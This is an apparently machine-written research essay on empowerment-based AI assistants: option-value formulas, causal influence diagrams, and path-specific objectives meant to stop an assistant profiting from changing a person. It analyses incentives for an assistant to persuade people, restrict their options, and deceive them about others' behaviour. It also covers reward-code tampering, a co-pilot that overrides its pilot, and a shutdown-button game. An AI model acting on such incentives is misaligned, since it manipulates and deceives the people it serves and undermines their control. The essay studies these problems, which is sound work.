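# Path-specific objectives that keep empowerment-based assistants from changing people's preferences

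## What an empowerment-based assistant maximizes and how causal diagrams describe it

An empowerment-based assistant is an AI system that aims to expand what a person can do, without first working out what the person wants. It maximizes some measure of option value, which is how much the person can bring about from their current situation. The best-known measure, empowerment, quantifies in bits how much a person's actions can determine later outcomes. Researchers have tried such assistants in simulated grids, video games and code-completion tools.

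The person is also part of the world that the assistant acts on. Several measures of option value depend on the person's preferences, habits or beliefs as well as on their surroundings, so an assistant can raise its score by changing the person. A path-specific objective is a proposed way to remove that gain by crediting the assistant only with effects that reach the person's options through the environment, while holding the person's inner state at what it would have been anyway. Stating this exactly requires a formula for option value and a way to represent cause and effect.

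### Helping without guessing the goal

In much of the earlier work on assistance, the machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them reach it. A standard formal version is the assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward function (a score for outcomes) that only the person knows.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues argued in *AvE* (2020) that inferring a person's goal can go wrong when the machine's model of human behaviour is wrong or when its list of candidate goals leaves out the real one. In their example, a robot controls four doors, A to D, and the person wants to reach C. A robot that infers goals wrongly settles on B, while a robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

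They also ran the comparison in a simulated grid, where a person walked straight towards a goal square and heavy blocks stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and see everything except the goal. In one scenario, four blocks boxed the person in at the centre of the grid. With a list of two candidate goals that included the true one, the goal-guessing assistant succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the list omitted the true goal, and to 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck until time ran out. The empowerment-based assistant succeeded every time, in an average of 4.8 steps. Guessing is therefore faster when the designer has a short, correct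 list of goals, but empowerment is useful because designers often don't have one.

A deeper worry is that there may be no goal to infer. Myers and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people act against their stated goals, do not always know what their goals are, and change their minds. Heitzig and Potham (2025) add in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that human preferences are non-identifiable, meaning that the same behaviour fits more than one set of preferences. Their assistant holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it still needs a model of how people behave once they have a goal.

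Coding assistants provide a more everyday reason. A language model often suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then spends time repairing the one part that rested on a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains an assistant to stop earlier. Using programs that people had already written, it trains the assistant to suggest only the longest continuation that a pretrained language model can predict well enough. The assistant then fills in the boilerplate and leaves the real decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often, while it made 38% fewer suggestions. Because the study is small and the training rule uses predictability as a stand-in for empowerment, the results are decent evidence that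 people like an assistant that stops at the right point, but weaker evidence for any particular formula.

### Three measures of option value

The formulas rest on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a random variable $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and a later state $S$, it is $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A)$, where $H(S\mid A)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the state once the action is known.

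Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a channel capacity, a quantity that engineers use for the most information a noisy line can carry. Here the "line" runs from what an agent does to what it later perceives. In the notation of Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an agent in situation $r$ has empowerment

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S\mid r).$$

$A$ can be a single action or a whole sequence fixed in advance. Because the maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, empowerment measures only the agent's potential, regardless of what the agent will do. Owning a corkscrew, for example, raises an agent's empowerment even if the agent never uses it.

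If every action has exactly one outcome, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the state, so $H(S\mid A)=0$ and the formula reduces to $H(S)$. Entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

Channel capacity takes a lot of computation outside small, simple environments. Du and colleagues wanted people in the training loop, so they replaced it with a crude but fast proxy. They simulated random actions from the current state and took the variance of the final states. In the grid, this proxy did nearly as well as channel capacity, succeeding 99% or 100% of the time but taking more steps. It is now mostly of historical interest. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, so moving two rooms further apart raises the proxy without giving anyone a new choice.

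Myers and colleagues changed the quantity itself. Their effective empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the human's and the robot's policies, their rules for choosing actions. The human's action at time $t$ is $a^H_t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later terms less weight. Because the sum runs over time, the assistant also gains by preparing situations in which the person will have control later.

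Effective empowerment drops the maximum over $p(a)$. It measures the influence of the person's actions under their actual policy, whereas Klyubin's quantity uses the policy that maximizes that influence. The motive was partly practical, since an assistant can only sample the behaviour it sees. Myers and colleagues also consider the resulting help better targeted, because the assistant works towards futures the person tends to pursue and not ones they never seek.

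Widening someone's options in this sense does not always get them what they want. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing its own empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment has the same problem, so it gives little help to someone who wants to reach such a state. Myers and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. Suppose that the person picks better actions with higher probability, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible reward functions are spread uniformly. Then, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment yields a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The theorem depends strongly on the uniform spread, but real people's goals cluster heavily. The bound also concerns an average over goals, so it guarantees nothing for a particular person with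 an unusual goal.

Goal-based power brings goals back in, though only possible ones. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. In their 2025 paper Heitzig and Potham define the power of person $h$ in state $s$ as

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person attains goal $g$ if they hold it. Roughly, the formula counts the goals within reach and takes the logarithm. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, which penalizes unreliability. Take $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes at stake, can attain each with probability one half, and has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

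The probabilities come from a model of the person. In the 2025 version the modelled person acts partly from habit, following a default policy, and partly by weighing up actions with limited rationality. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the formula but take the model of behaviour as given and replace the probability with a discounted one:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

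The capability $C_h^g(s)$ is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world has reached an end state without the goal being met. Otherwise, it is $\gamma_h$, a discount factor below 1, times the capability expected one step later. The paper also derives the logarithm and the power law from axioms. One axiom, for instance, requires that power add up when a person faces two unrelated situations at once. The discount factor is explicitly chosen for simplicity.

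This measure is related to channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham show that, in a one-shot choice, goal-based power is at least as large as Klyubin's empowerment if each goal is a single outcome, $\zeta$ is 1 and the person is fully rational. The inequality can fail if the modelled person is less than fully rational, because this lowers goal-based power but not channel capacity.

### Three doors

A toy example illustrates the differences. A person faces three doors, Left, Right and Third, each leading to a different outcome. Left and Right start open, and the assistant can open Third. The person chooses among the open doors with probabilities proportional to fixed weights: 8 for Left, 1 for Right and 1 for Third.

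Every door leads to exactly one outcome, so channel capacity is the logarithm of the number of open doors, regardless of the weights. It is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit with two doors and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits with three.

They matter for effective empowerment. There is only one choice to make, so the sum over time shrinks to a single mutual information, and since the door settles the outcome, this equals the entropy of the person's choice. With Left and Right open the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9:

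$$\tfrac{8}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{8} + \tfrac{1}{9}\log_2 9 \approx 0.151 + 0.352 = 0.503 \text{ bits}.$$

With all three open they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

$$0.8\log_2 1.25 + 2\times 0.1\log_2 10 \approx 0.258 + 0.664 = 0.922 \text{ bits}.$$

Both values are well below the capacities because the person nearly always goes Left, so learning their choice adds little to what one could already guess about where they will end up.

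Goal-based power also requires an assumption about what the person does when they hold a particular goal. Suppose each outcome is a goal and $\zeta = 2$ in the 2025 formula. If the person always walks through the door that leads to their goal, every open door contributes 1 to the sum, and the results match the channel capacities. Now suppose the person ignores the goal half the time and follows the old weights instead. With two doors open, they reach Left when it is their goal with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac89 \approx 0.944$, and Right when it is their goal with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac19 \approx 0.556$. The squares add up to 1.201, so the power is 0.264 bits. With three doors open, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.55 and 0.55, the squares add up to 1.415, and the power is 0.501 bits.

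| Measure | Left and Right open | All three open |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 1 | 1.585 |
| Effective empowerment | 0.503 | 0.922 |
| Goal-based power, no habit | 1 | 1.585 |
| Goal-based power, half habit | 0.264 | 0.501 |

An assistant with any of these objectives opens the third door, but the objectives differ in how much the person's own ways of choosing count towards the score.

### Models of cause and effect

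Those formulas don't show how an action changes the score. To represent that, researchers use structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the version relevant here. A structural causal model has background variables, which stand for everything the modeller leaves unexplained, and a probability distribution over them. It also has the variables of interest, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes and its own background variable. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are set, the functions determine all the other variables.

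An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. This is different from observing that $X$ equals $x$. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a lawn whose sprinkler is on with probability 0.5. Observing that the grass is healthy raises this probability to 0.9, but transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves it at 0.5, because the health of the grass does not affect the sprinkler.

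The potential response $Y_x$ is the value that a variable $Y$ would take under $do(X=x)$. Potential responses can also be nested. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Doing so changes attendance $A$, and it also changes test performance $T$ directly, since students can watch the recording. Write $l$ for "online" and suppose that the lecture is in fact not online. Then $A_l$ is the attendance there would have been with the lecture online, and the nested response $T_{A_l}$ is the test performance that would result from that attendance with the lecture still not online. This response can't be observed, because it combines attendance from one scenario with everything else from another. It isolates the part of the effect that runs through attendance, and path-specific objectives depend on nested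 responses to isolate effects in the same way.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes an agent. Its arrows run from causes to effects and never form a cycle. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it maximizes, and the remaining nodes represent everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. A structural causal influence model adds functions and background variables for every node except the decision. The agent's policy supplies the missing function, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

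The diagram for the three doors needs four nodes. A square $D$ represents the assistant's decision whether to open Third or leave it shut. An arrow leads from $D$ to a circle $O$, the set of open doors. A second circle, $W$, represents the person's weights, and no arrow enters it because the weights are fixed. Arrows from $O$ and $W$ lead to a diamond $U$, the utility, which here is the person's effective empowerment.

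### When an agent gains by influencing something

An older concept, value of control, is too broad to identify which of these variables the assistant would use its decision to influence. It covers any variable the agent would benefit from setting if it could. Carey and colleagues observe that a chess program would always have this kind of incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, whether or not it had any way to do so.

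The instrumental control incentive adds the requirement that the agent's decision can reach the variable. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would take under some alternative decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ the utility if $X$ took that value while everything else went on as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa],$$

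where $pa$ is what the agent observes before it decides. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, offer a helpful way to read this. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there.

In the doors example, the optimal decision is to open Third, which gives $U = 0.922$. The alternative $d$ is to leave it shut. If only $O$, the set of open doors, changes in response to the switch to $d$, utility drops to 0.503, so there is an instrumental control incentive on $O$. The weights don't depend on the decision, so $W_d = W$, utility stays at 0.922, and there is no such incentive on the weights.

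The calculation is often unnecessary. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ to a utility node $U$ through $X$. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change $X$ or a change in $X$ cannot alter the utility, so $U_{X_d}$ and $U$ are equal regardless of the numbers. For any diagram that does have such a path, they show how to construct a set of functions under which the incentive appears.

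Their example is a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. These influenced opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its utility, so the diagram allows for an incentive to shape them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the decision, so the diagram allows no incentive to change them.

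The same thing happens in the doors example if the assistant can shift the weights by talking to the person. The diagram then gains an arrow from $D$ to $W$. This creates a path from the decision through the person's inclinations to the utility, so the test flags the inclinations.

A diagram admits an incentive if some choice of functions would produce it, which doesn't mean the incentive is actually present. A missing path rules the incentive out whatever the functions are. In the four-door example from Du and colleagues, door D is on a path from the robot's decision to the person's empowerment, since opening it would help if C were shut. But opening B and C is already optimal, and D changes nothing under that policy, so there is no incentive on D. The test also doesn't measure strength, so it cannot distinguish an assistant that gains a thousandth of a bit by influencing someone from one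 that gains most of its score that way. Everitt and colleagues list this among the test's limits, and add that the modeller has to know the causal arrows. These are often easy to know for an agent's objective, because the designer wrote it, but much harder for a person's preferences.

The theorem covers a single decision, but a real assistant makes many. The test still applies unchanged if we treat the assistant's whole policy as one decision made at the start. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note the drawback that the diagram no longer shows which action the incentive belongs to.

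## Finding where the assistant gains by changing the person

To apply the path test to an assistant, we need a diagram that separates the person from their surroundings. The decision, the environment and the option value get one node each, as in the door example. The person's inner state needs several, because the measures treat its parts differently:

- preferences, or what the person currently wants
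- habits, or what they do without weighing it up
- beliefs about the world and about other people
- rationality, or how reliably they pick the action that serves a goal
- skill, or how reliably an action works once they have picked it

Arrows from the decision to these inner nodes represent influence. If the assistant can talk to the person, the diagram needs most of these arrows. It needs some even if the assistant is silent, because people adapt to what they see the assistant do, and Heitzig and Potham include this adaptation in their 2026 model. The arrows into option value are easier to draw because they follow from the formula, and an inner variable gets one if changing it can change the score.

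For a single choice by the person, the table shows whether a path runs from the decision through each variable to option value.

| Inner variable | Effective empowerment | Channel capacity | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | yes | no | no |
| Habits | yes | no | yes |
| Beliefs | yes | no | yes |
| Rationality | yes | no | yes |
| Skill | yes | yes | yes |

### Effective empowerment and the undecided person

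Effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves, so anything that changes their behaviour can change the score. Suppose the assistant in the three-door example can, instead of opening Third, talk to the person until they care equally about Left and Right. The person then picks each of those doors with probability one half, and effective empowerment rises from 0.503 bits to 1 bit. Opening Third would raise it to only 0.922 bits, so the assistant talks to the person and leaves Third shut.

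Applying the definition of an instrumental control incentive confirms this. Utility is 1 under the optimal decision. If the assistant switches to doing nothing, but only the person's weights respond to the switch, the weights go back to 8 and 1 and utility falls to 0.503. This drop shows that the incentive on the weights is actually present, rather than just possible.

Persuasion beats the third door once it brings the person's odds of choosing Left over Right just below two to one, so it doesn't have to make them completely indifferent. If the assistant can do both, it does, and the score is 1.585 bits. Undoing only the persuasion would then lower the score by 0.663 bits, while shutting only the door would lower it by 0.585, so more of the score depends on the change in the person than on the new option.

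The score here is just the entropy of the person's choice, so it is highest when the choice is least predictable, whatever the reason. The assistant could get the same 1 bit by swapping the labels on the doors. A person who still prefers Left but can't tell which door it is will choose at random, and will reach Left half the time instead of eight times out of nine.

In a single step, persuasion can add at most the gap between effective empowerment and channel capacity, which is 0.497 bits with two doors open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a theorem linking effective empowerment to reward, but the theorem assumes that the person's reward function is drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the person wants.

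### Channel capacity over one step and over several

Channel capacity already assumes the best behaviour, so persuasion gains nothing in a single step. Skill still matters, because it affects what the person's actions do. Suppose the person has an unsteady hand and ends up at the wrong door one time in ten. With two doors, capacity is then

$$1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.531 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(0.1)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Training that steadies the hand brings it back to 1 bit. Opening the third door instead would give 1.016 bits if the errors are split evenly between the other two doors. The two kinds of help are worth almost the same, so a slightly shakier hand would make training the better choice.

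Channel capacity doesn't depend on what a person knows. In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) observes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Because we could type that sequence, channel capacity counts the money as already ours, and an assistant that maximized it would gain nothing by telling us the password. Cannell suggests counting only the actions that a person could realistically work out. That would make the measure more sensible, but the assistant could again affect its score through the person's beliefs and rationality.

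The person's preferences also affect the assistant's objective again when it plans over several steps, because it adds up the person's channel capacity in the situations they will reach, and their own choices help determine which situations those are. Suppose that Left leads to a room with one exit, Right to a room with four, and Third to a room with two, so the channel capacities in these rooms are 0, 2 and 1 bits. Suppose also that the assistant adds the capacity at the doors to the expected capacity in the next room, without discounting.

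| Assistant's action | At the doors | In the next room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.222 | 1.222 |
| Open Third | 1.585 | 0.3 | 1.885 |
| Lock Left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuade the person to go Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The path now runs from the decision to the person's preferences, then to the room they end up in, and then to option value. Persuasion scores highest by a wide margin, even though the formula for channel capacity doesn't include preferences. Effective empowerment creates the same incentive over time, in addition to the one it already creates in a single step.

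Locking Left also beats opening Third. Locking Left changes only the environment and leaves the person's inner state alone, so a rule against using the person's preferences wouldn't prevent it.

Real choices often look like the room with one exit. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for where to go on holiday. The paper raises this as a safety risk, because an assistant that maximizes empowerment might get in the family's way. It could make the decision harder to carry out or talk them out of it.

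### Goal-based power, habits and rationality

Goal-based power adds up the person's chances of achieving each goal they might have, so their current goal doesn't affect it. Heitzig and Potham's robot also averages over possible goals when it predicts behaviour, which keeps current preferences off the path over several steps as well. This is an advantage over the other two measures.

The protection depends on ignoring what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that a designer could explore a middle ground, in which the robot learns about a person's goals and gives more weight to the ones the person is more likely to have. Preferences would then affect the score, and the robot could gain by getting the person to want whatever is easiest to reach.

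Habits are already on the path. In the version of the door example where the person acts from habit half the time, power was 0.264 bits with two doors and 0.501 bits with three. Suppose the assistant can instead train the person to act from habit only a quarter of the time. With two doors, the person then reaches Left with probability 0.972 when Left is their goal, and Right with probability 0.778 when Right is their goal. Power is now 0.632 bits, so the assistant gains more by weakening the habit than by opening the third door.

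The content of the habit also matters, and changing it moves goal-based power in the opposite direction to effective empowerment. If the habit stays at half strength but becomes indifferent between the two doors, the person reaches either goal with probability 0.75, and power falls from 0.264 to 0.170 bits. If the habit is always to go Left, the person reaches one goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.5, and power rises to 0.322 bits.

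This comes from the exponent $\zeta$, which is 2 in the example. Squaring the probabilities favours one sure goal and one doubtful goal over two fairly likely ones. Heitzig and Potham intend this, and one of their axioms requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. But when the unreliability comes from the person's own habits, the robot also gains by making a one-sided person more one-sided.

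The assistant has a stronger incentive to change how rational the person is. Heitzig and Potham (2025) represent rationality with a parameter $\beta_h$. When $\beta_h$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the action that best serves their goal. Heitzig and Potham write that if $\beta_h$ differs between states, the assistant has an incentive to choose states where it is larger.

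Their analysis of menus shows how much this can matter. The robot offers $k$ actions, each of which is certain to achieve a different goal. A person with no habits picks the right one with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h}+k-1)$, so their power is

$$\log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta_h}}{e^{\beta_h}+k-1}.$$

A longer menu serves more goals but leads to more mistakes, and power peaks at about $k = (e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta_h = 2$, the best menu has six options and gives 1.09 bits, so the robot can't gain any more by changing the menu. But if it can raise $\beta_h$ to 3, the same six options give 1.94 bits, and a menu of 19 gives 2.40 bits.

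A robot might raise $\beta_h$ by letting someone sleep before they decide, or by giving them a drug that sharpens their attention. The formula treats these alike and does not determine which of them counts as help.

An assistant's choices also depend on its predictions about what the person will do. In one of the 2025 examples, a person can use a robot's help to pursue the equivalent of 100 goals, and the robot decides whether to enable a button that would destroy it. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot never enables the button if the person has a 1% chance per step of pressing it. At 0.1%, the robot enables it if the person would keep at least about 92 of those goals without its help. Heitzig and Potham treat the chance of a press as fixed. A robot that could lower it by talking to the person would gain, because it could then enable the button, which adds to the person's power, with little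 risk that the person would press it.

### Beliefs, true and false

Goal-based power also depends on what the person expects the robot to do. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can perform task A or task B and a person with two buttons. If the person doesn't know what the buttons do, they press one at random and get the task they want half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, their power is $\log_2(2\times\tfrac14) = -1$ bit. If the robot commits to a rule and labels the buttons, a fully rational person gets whichever task they want, and their power is 1 bit. The 2-bit gain comes entirely from changing the person's beliefs, and the new beliefs are true.

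Both papers suggest that the robot might also mislead people about how others will behave if doing so raises total power. The 2026 paper offers this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, but the 2025 paper works through an example game. Two fully rational people each have one goal, and each can cooperate or defect. Each person's chance of reaching their goal depends on both choices.

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
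|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither person would gain by changing only their own choice. In each, one person defects and is certain to reach their goal, while the other cooperates and reaches theirs a third of the time.

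Suppose the robot can choose what they believe about each other. If each believes the other will defect, both cooperate. Each then expects a one-in-three chance but has a three-in-four chance.

The robot prefers this because its objective gives extra weight to people with little power. In the 2025 version, the robot adds up the inverse square of each person's probability and tries to keep the sum small. The full objective raises this sum to a further power, which doesn't change the ranking here. The sum is $1 + 9 = 10$ in either equilibrium and $2\times\tfrac{16}{9} \approx 3.56$ when both people are deceived.

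The general pattern Heitzig and Potham have in mind occurs in some coordination games and dilemmas, where people who understand each other correctly settle into a bad equilibrium and the outcome with the most total power is far from any equilibrium. A robot that can shape people's beliefs can move them towards the better outcome by misleading them.

The example is limited because the robot can set beliefs freely and the game is played only once. If it were repeated, both people would see after the first round that the other had cooperated, so the robot would have to keep deceiving them. The person who would have defected in equilibrium is also worse off, going from certain success to a three-in-four chance.

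In both papers, Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. This defence is weak because their measure of power does not account for whether people have been deceived, and the dispute is about whether it should. As a remedy, they propose penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. That would discourage the lie in this game, but it covers only beliefs about other people.

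### Would it make everyone want power?

Cannell's essay argues for building AI that empowers humans. Cannell concludes that a safe AI can simply empower us, without a detailed model of human values, because nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. He argues that as the discount factor approaches 1, so that the distant future counts nearly as much as the present, planning for a person's empowerment converges to planning for their values, at least for a wide class of values. He makes an exception for short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, which the AI would have to learn about separately.

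Cannell asks whether such an AI would try to change our brains or values, and answers "Yes and no." He expects it to put most of its effort into improving itself at first, although he calls influencing people with clever words "fairly low hanging fruit". Later, human minds might become the main limit on human empowerment, and the AI would then have an incentive to change them. He thinks such changes would probably be in our long-term interest.

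In the comments, Charlie Steiner objects that this AI ignores what people want power for. It would even oppose their using power, since that often means giving some up. It would score highest by persuading or rewriting people to want power for its own sake, so a kind person and a sadist would end up with the same aims. Another commenter compares an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing them to be more power-hungry. Both leave the person more powerful from Tuesday onwards, and the commenter can't see how the formula would distinguish the two.

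Cannell replies that an AI maximizing someone's long-term empowerment has no reason to change their long-term values, because power serves those values whatever they are. It also has to preserve the person's identity, or it would be empowering somebody else. An AI more capable than humans wouldn't need to brainwash people into producing wealth, because it could produce wealth more effectively by itself. But he accepts a weaker form of the objection, that the AI would tend to erase the differences between you and "the maximally longtermist version of you". To limit this, he suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's and using learned human values for the short term.

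Steiner argues that the point about identity isn't enough, because the AI would treat identity as a constraint and look for the most powerful being that still passes as you.

A later post, *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023), treats the pull towards a maximally long-term self as the central difficulty and proposes maximizing the diversity of states in the universe instead. A commenter defends the convergence argument and considers the short-term error the least worrying problem, because short-term wants should be the easiest to learn. The commenter also makes a point very close to Steiner's worry. If agents care about the distant future as much as the present, each of them does best by first taking control of the universe, so their different values hardly show in what they do.

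Cannell's claim is exactly true for channel capacity in a single step, where the assistant gains nothing by changing what the person wants. Over two steps in the rooms example, the person's liking for Left keeps the total at 1.222 bits, and persuading them to go Right raises it to 3. That liking need not be short-sighted, though Cannell could say it is. Someone might want the small room for its own sake, just as a family might want a child more than a free choice of holidays. Cannell's point about wealth concerns which method takes less effort, and by his own account persuasion takes little. I think the objection succeeds as a claim about incentives, but how strongly a real assistant would act on them remains open.

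### What trained assistants have done

None of the experiments in these works shows a trained assistant changing a person's preferences, habits or beliefs. This is weak evidence that the incentives are harmless, because the assistants had little or no opportunity to act on them.

Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The first phase of training produced a model of how the person behaves, and the second held that model fixed while the robot learned, so the robot couldn't make the person more rational or change their habits. It also couldn't mislead the person about anyone else, because there was nobody else in the grid. The 2026 paper contains no experiments.

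The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learned to help in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91.3, against 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random. The partner was a program trained beforehand to imitate human players, and the paper lists the lack of tests with real people as a limitation. The paper also mentions a setting in which the person keeps learning alongside the assistant, which would be a natural place to look for incentives to change the person, because the assistant's behaviour could shape what the person learns.

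The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues tested worked with real people, but it learned from programs people had already written, so nothing it did in training could change how anyone programmed.

Trained assistants have interfered with people in other ways. Du and colleagues built a co-pilot for Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and trained it on a mixture of the game's reward and the pilot's empowerment. A commenter on Cannell's essay quotes their finding that the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and hover when empowerment had too much weight. Landing leaves a pilot with fewer places to go. Cannell replies that the game is too short for his argument to apply, and that landing safely would be the empowering choice if the pilot had limited fuel and a life to lead afterwards.

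Cannell himself describes a similar failure in a grid experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues. With a long enough planning horizon, their assistant opened a door and let the person go down a tunnel to a reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the way because the tunnel offered few options. In both failures, the assistant restricted what people could do without changing their inner states, as the assistant that locks Left does. An objective that removes only the gains from changing the person would leave these restrictions in place.

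## Writing an objective that credits only effects through the environment

The path test traces the problem to arrows that run from the assistant's decision through the person's inner state to option value. Because an assistant that talks to people will influence them, a designer can't remove those arrows from the world, but can remove them from the model that computes the assistant's score. The assistant could still persuade people, but doing so would no longer raise its score.

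### Ignoring one channel

An early version of the idea came from Chris Olah, and Taylor (2016) helped turn it into a formula in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*. An AI takes an action $A$ that can affect $B$ and $C$. It should maximize a utility $U(C)$ while ignoring any effect on $C$ that runs through $B$. In Taylor's example, $C$ is the reward the AI receives and $B$ is the source code of the program that computes it. The AI should pursue reward but get no credit for increasing it by rewriting the code.

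The formula gives the AI two separate actions, $A$ and $A'$:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A\sim d,\;\; A'\sim d',\;\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

The action $A$ comes from the distribution $d$ and affects only $B$, while the action $A'$ comes from $d'$ and has every other effect. A distribution $d$ is optimal if, when $d$ determines $B$, no alternative $d'$ scores higher than $d' = d$. Taylor uses a fixed-point theorem to show that an optimal $d$ always exists, although it may have to be random.

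A commenter on the post describes an AI that outputs 0 or 1 and earns 1 point if an opponent's output differs from its own. The opponent sees the AI's output and copies it, so the AI always earns 0. Suppose the objective ignores the effect through the opponent. If the AI favours 1, the opponent's output in the formula is usually 1, so the AI would score better by switching to 0. The reverse holds if it favours 0. The AI's policy is stable only if it picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the objective then gives it an average score of 0.5, although it still earns 0 points.

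This gap can greatly reduce real utility. In a game of Taylor's, an AI has ten steps, and on each it can make a paperclip or shut down for good. A person presses a shutdown button once there are eight paperclips. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps the AI spends shut down if somebody does. Another commenter calculates that the optimal policy under an objective that ignores the effect through the button is to shut down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise to make paperclips until the person presses the button. This policy scores 50/9 (about 5.6) on that objective, but its real expected utility is 10/9 (about 1.1). Making seven paperclips and then shutting down would give a utility of 7.

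Any objective that ignores a channel can give a score that differs from what happens. But the circularity in Taylor's rule arises only because the policy under evaluation also determines $B$, and a designer can avoid it by having a separate, fixed action determine $B$ instead.

### Effects along chosen paths

Statisticians had already worked out how to compare an action with a fixed alternative along only some of its paths. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect includes any effects through the aspirin. To find the effect of the drug alone, we have to hold aspirin fixed, which we can do in two ways.

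A controlled direct effect fixes aspirin at a dose that the researcher chooses. A natural direct effect fixes it at whatever dose the patient would have taken without the drug. Writing $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Z$ for aspirin and $Y$ for recovery, the natural direct effect is

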